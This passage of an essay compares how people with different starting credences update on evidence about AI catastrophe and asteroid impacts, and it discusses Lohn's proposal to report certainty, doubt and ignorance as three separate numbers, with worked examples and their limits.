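The post is easier to defend if it claims only that most evidence about AI catastrophe is weak. Suppose Nora and Omar agree that some piece of bad behaviour by a new model is 1.2 times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Nora starts with a credence of 50 per cent, so her odds rise from 1 to 1.2 and her credence to 1.2/2.2, or 54.5 per cent. Omar's credence rises from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The table shows how they would respond to stronger evidence.

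| Likelihood ratio | Nora, starting at 50% | Omar, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 50.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% |

At first the evidence widens the gap between them, from 49 percentage points to 53 and then to 82. The evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so Nora's odds are always 99 times Omar's. They come to agree only when the evidence is strong enough to push both of them close to certainty. Fifty independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.2, would be enough if they all pointed the same way, since 1.2⁵⁰ is about 9,100. If half pointed the other way with the same strength, Nora and Omar would end up where they started.

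Asteroids are different because astronomers can get very strong evidence about them. Suppose they find one that might hit the Earth, and Nora and Omar again start at 50 per cent and 1 per cent. A few more nights of observation could easily yield positions that are 10,000 times as probable on a collision course as on a near miss, which would take both of them to the bottom row of the table. This would work for a one-off collision even if nothing like it had ever happened before. The reader who commented on the 2026 post imagined aliens who see a meteor the size of the Moon heading for their planet, which has never been hit. The author agreed that the aliens could estimate their danger, because they would know how gravity works from watching other things. People disagree about the mechanism by which AI might cause a catastrophe.

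Scientists can estimate the risk from undiscovered asteroids by extrapolating from the record of small impacts, but they also need to know how large an impact would be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions about physics to work out how much energy it takes to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

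Such calculations can still be wrong. Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg argue in the abstract of *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that the expert's reasoning is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion, but the reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability would be 1 per cent if it were. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a mistake. People who agree on the calculation can therefore still disagree about the risk if they disagree about how far to trust the calculation. Centuries of successful predictions in astronomy limit that kind of disagreement about asteroids.

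### Three numbers instead of one

Lohn suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, May 2026) that people stop trying to express all their uncertainty about AI as a probability. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance and argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance.

Lohn gives the example of a die with only three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. An observer knows of only one star on the six faces, so her evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two faces are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and Lohn calls this 4/6 Plausibility. Going by the visible faces, she might put the probability of a star at 1/3, but the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures her ignorance. If she could see all six faces, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

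Lohn would like AI experts to give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), their certainty that there won't be (N), and their ignorance (I). The probability is C/(C + N). For the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the formula gives 1/3 as before. In practice, policymakers would ask an expert for a probability as usual, and add two questions about how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

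The extra answers could show what a disagreement is about. Lohn discusses a study in which sceptics about AI risk put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. Both groups could have had the same Belief:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
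| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

If these were their numbers, the two groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against one, so the concerned group would be wasting its time by repeating the case for worrying. Lohn invented the numbers because nobody had asked the two groups the extra questions. The concerned group is known, however, to have given more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

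Belief is not a credence in de Finetti's sense. If Mr B used his Beliefs about the die as prices, he would sell a £1 ticket on a star for about 17p and one on no star for about 33p. Ms A would buy both for 50p and collect £1. Mr B could protect himself by selling a ticket for no less than its Plausibility, which is 67p for a star, and buying it for no more than its Belief. But de Finetti's procedure requires him to name a single price for buying and selling. He might reasonably complain that this hides how little he knows about the die. De Finetti could reply that Mr B can express his ignorance in other bets, such as on how many of the hidden faces have stars.

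Lohn's method doesn't produce agreement when experts pool their opinions either. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain, and each assigns the rest to safety. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. One standard rule discards the conflict and rescales the other numbers, which makes Belief and Plausibility both 0.042. Another counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. If each expert instead leaves the rest undecided, both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities.
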